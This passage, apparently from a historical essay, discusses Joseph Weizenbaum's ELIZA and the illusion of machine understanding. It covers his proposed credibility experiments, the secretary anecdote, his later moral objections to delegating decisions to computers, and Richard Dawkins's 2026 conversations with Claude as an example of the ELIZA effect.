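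Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes, without any help from the psychiatrist, that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Similarly, people who played against the five-in-a-row program could interpret a sudden block as a change of plan.

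The script contains a little knowledge. It ranks the word "everybody" above "I", so ELIZA can answer "I know everybody laughed at me" with "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who say "everybody" very often mean somebody specific.

He also describes a way the illusion can fail that the 1962 article does not mention. An odd reply may at first improve the user's opinion of the program, because the user invents a clever reason for it. But if the excuses become too elaborate, the user may decide, without learning anything about how the program works, that it is not so smart after all.

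### The experiments he proposed

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum also sketches experiments on what he calls credibility. In one, the experimenter would lead subjects to believe that a person in another room was typing the replies. Weizenbaum asks how to write a script that sustains this belief for a long time, and how to make the program worse in controlled steps until subjects stop believing a person is there. He also asks how much it matters what the experimenter tells subjects at the start. He proposes telling other subjects that they are talking to a machine, and finding out what the conversation leads them to believe about it.

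These experiments would have supplied much of what the 1962 formula lacked. They would have defined "fooled" as believing that a person was typing, and an experimenter could have counted the believers and timed them. The last experiment would have tested what people believe about a program when they know it is one, which the formula does not separate out.

As far as anyone knows, Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, his papers at MIT include a signed outline for an article on them, but the article apparently never got beyond a draft. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard did use ELIZA to study two-person communication. They complained that arguments over the computer's alleged intelligence could distract from that work. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how people made sense of such conversations, but never published the research.

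Five years after joking about programmers who fool people, Weizenbaum was building a program that would show its users what it had not understood. In the 1967 paper he writes that everyone sometimes conceals a misunderstanding, perhaps out of politeness, but that a program should not do so as a general strategy. He had replaced ELIZA with a new version that could calculate and expose gaps in its knowledge. When a user gives the radius of a ball and asks for its area, the program first asks whether it may treat the ball as a circle. When the user says no, it suggests a sphere, and gives an answer only after that.

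### The secretary who wanted privacy

Weizenbaum's best-known story about ELIZA, which he told in 1967, seems to contradict the idea that understanding a program ends the illusion. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time, and one day she asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he writes. After typing a few sentences while he watched, she asked him to leave the room. He presents this as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

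He told the story again in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage quoted by McCarty (2023) in *Weizenbaum's secretary*. The events are nearly the same, but Weizenbaum, who had reported them as a success in 1967, now says that he was "startled" by how deeply people became involved with the program. Berry and Ciston (2024), who belong to a group studying ELIZA's archives, quote his conclusion from such cases that very short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

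Weizenbaum is the only source for the story, since nobody has published the secretary's own account. Berry and Ciston considered whether she was fictional or a composite of several users, partly because Weizenbaum was fond of cons. They also found signs that he had edited the sample conversation before publishing it. In a transcript from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, but the published version has her mother instead. Later writers often assume that this user was the secretary, though Weizenbaum does not say so. In August 2024, Berry and Ciston added that they believed they knew the secretary's name "with a high degree of certainty". She therefore probably existed, but this does not confirm what she said to him.

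Even if the story is accurate, it is weak evidence of delusion. Weizenbaum was watching her type, and people want privacy when they write in a diary, even though they don't think it understands them. He also told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never step out of the role. If he told her the same, she may have been following his instructions.

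The story doesn't refute the 1962 argument either, because knowing that something is a machine is different from knowing how it works. The people who played five-in-a-row presumably knew that their opponent was a computer. A better counterexample would be someone who had heard ELIZA's rules explained and still confided in it. IEEE Spectrum, in a popular history of the program, reports that users' sense of intimacy survived Weizenbaum's explanations. It gives no source, and Weizenbaum doesn't mention any such explanation in his story about the secretary.

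People now call the wider tendency the ELIZA effect. IEEE Spectrum credits Weizenbaum with the name, but Berry and Ciston say others coined it later. They quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 described it as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols. By this definition, a person can show the effect while knowing that the program is a machine, and even knowing its rules. The effect is therefore broader than the one in the 1962 article, where the observer stops being impressed after learning how the program works.

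Publishing ELIZA's method had mixed results. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, read the 1966 paper and thought "I bet I could write something to do that", almost exactly what Weizenbaum's observer says before dismissing a program as a curio. But Cosell thought ELIZA was "way cool" and wrote his own version. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Cosell's version spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a magazine printed another version for home computers in 1977. Many hobbyists typed that one in themselves, so they could see all of its code. Explaining ELIZA may have spoiled it for some readers, but it also helped the program reach a much larger audience, many of whom had never read the explanation.

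### What computers ought not to do

The main claim of *Computer Power and Human Reason* is that it is morally wrong to hand certain decisions to computers, however capable they become. Buchanan's (1976) *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* describes the book's subject as the immorality of using computers for "tasks that ought to be done only by humans". RAND's review, *A Computer and Its Man*, adds that Weizenbaum thought some kinds of research ought not to be done.

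According to the University of St Andrews' lecture notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum objects to using artificial intelligence in some situations but does not argue that it is impossible. His larger target is what he calls the "imperialism of instrumental reason", roughly the habit of treating every question as one about the best means to an end. The notes mention his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not feel strongly enough to oppose it on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

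None of this is in the 1962 article, which doesn't discuss whether a computer should do something. The worst harm it describes is someone feeling a little fooled, and Weizenbaum ends with ideas for making the machine play better. The moral claim doesn't follow from the earlier argument either. If a program only seems to understand its patients, that is a good reason not to use it as a therapist. But that reason wouldn't apply to a later program that really did understand them, while the 1976 objection still would.

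The 1966 paper comes closer. Weizenbaum notes there that people increasingly base important decisions on computer output and have to judge how far to believe it. He writes that ELIZA shows how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgment that deserves belief. "A certain danger lurks there", he adds. But this warning is about trusting a machine too much, not about decisions that would be wrong to delegate even to a trustworthy one.

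In 1967 Weizenbaum had still not objected in print to computer therapy on moral grounds. The psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby had proposed using conversational programs with real patients, and Weizenbaum replied only that unsolved technical problems would delay this for a very long time. He even thought the material might lead to some therapeutic developments. He also argued that nobody fully understands anybody else, so it is unfair to demand full understanding of a machine. He wrote that, judged by the usual signs, such as asking relevant questions and solving the problem, his newer programs "understood what they were being told". These views are hard to reconcile with the idea that he had set out from the start to expose artificial intelligence. By 1972 he had turned to social questions. Weizenbaum (1972) opens *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* by mocking the typical essay on the subject,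 which praises the benefits of computers before adding a few cautions.

### Two readings of Weizenbaum's career

Jeff Shrager, in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, sees the same interest throughout Weizenbaum's work, from the game to the book. In his reading, Weizenbaum cared less about programs than about how people interpret them. Weizenbaum feared that people would misinterpret programs, and he built ELIZA as a platform for studying the problem.

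The proposed experiments and the unpublished outline are good evidence that Weizenbaum was interested in how people interpret programs, and his 1962 remarks about observers fit this too. Studying this was probably one of his purposes for ELIZA, but there is little sign before 1966 that he thought the matter dangerous. Shrager calls the opening of the 1962 article a "caustic screed" against AI and reprints it in full, but covers the rest in a few lines. The opening contains jokes about badly documented programs, and most of the article explains and tunes a method of play. The 1966 paper likewise gives most of its space to keywords and patterns and only a few paragraphs to credibility, and in 1967 Weizenbaum called DOCTOR "certainly fun".

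Gonçalves is less sympathetic, and argues that when Weizenbaum replaced Turing's question about learning with one about fooling people, he used the kind of machine that Turing had meant to exclude. The evidence includes a 1951 lecture in which Turing says that educating a machine by arranging its experiences so that it grows into a form planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves also blames Weizenbaum's influence for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in the early 1990s. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests.

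Turing would surely have thought little of ELIZA, whose replies Weizenbaum wrote by hand. But the lecture is about how to teach a machine honestly. The rule against any machine built specifically to pass the test is Gonçalves's inference from this passage and a similar one from 1950. Saying that Weizenbaum bypassed learning altogether also goes too far, because in the 1966 paper he hoped for a later ELIZA that would learn something from each person it talked to.

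One sentence of Weizenbaum's gives Gonçalves better support. After remarking that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, Weizenbaum calls this "a striking form of Turing's test", and he goes on to ask how to make it more rigorous. But Turing's interrogator is trying to find out which partner is the machine, whereas ELIZA worked best with people who had agreed to treat it as a psychiatrist, and such people are much easier to fool.

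Hindsight may have influenced both readings. Shrager sees in the 1962 article the beginnings of a worry that Weizenbaum expressed later, and Gonçalves sees those of a misuse of Turing's test. In February 1962 Weizenbaum had published nothing about conversation or therapy. A *Datamation* reader who knew only the article would have found a sharp observation about audiences, a joke at programmers' expense and a decent way to play five-in-a-row.

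### When nobody can print the rule

The observation about audiences still applies to some extent. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a 2026 book review, Gleick discusses the biologist Richard Dawkins, who published two essays in May about his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. When Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it did not know whether it had an inner life. Dawkins later gave it a novel he was writing, and its response so impressed him that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He also writes that in these conversations he totally forgets he is talking to machines.

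Gleick calls this a delusion and identifies it with the ELIZA effect. Like the story of the secretary, it is a single case, so it does not show how common the reaction is, though here the user gave his own account. Dawkins knows the philosophical literature on consciousness, so ignorance of the subject does not explain his reaction.

In 1962 Weizenbaum could answer an impressed observer by printing a formula and four weights. Nobody can do that for a modern chatbot, because developers derive its script from enormous amounts of text instead of writing it by hand, as *ELIZA Reinterpreted* points out. An observer who reads about this process learns how people made the program, but still cannot work out its next reply on paper and is unlikely to think "I could have written that". The 1962 article jokes that the programs with the highest IQs are those whose own authors have lost track of them,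 and modern chatbots would rank above all earlier programs by that measure.

That joke is no evidence that Dawkins is right, since being unable to explain a reply does not show that anything conscious produced it. But Gleick's dismissal also has a gap. He remarks that Dawkins wrote of Claude being pleased "as if an algorithm could be pleased". Weizenbaum's observer similarly called the program "merely mechanical", but at least did so after learning how it worked.

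The audience's opinion matters much less for some of what programs do. Anyone who learns how Victoria searches for wins at five-in-a-row may well decide it is merely mechanical, but its proof that the first player can always win on a 15-by-15 board still holds.
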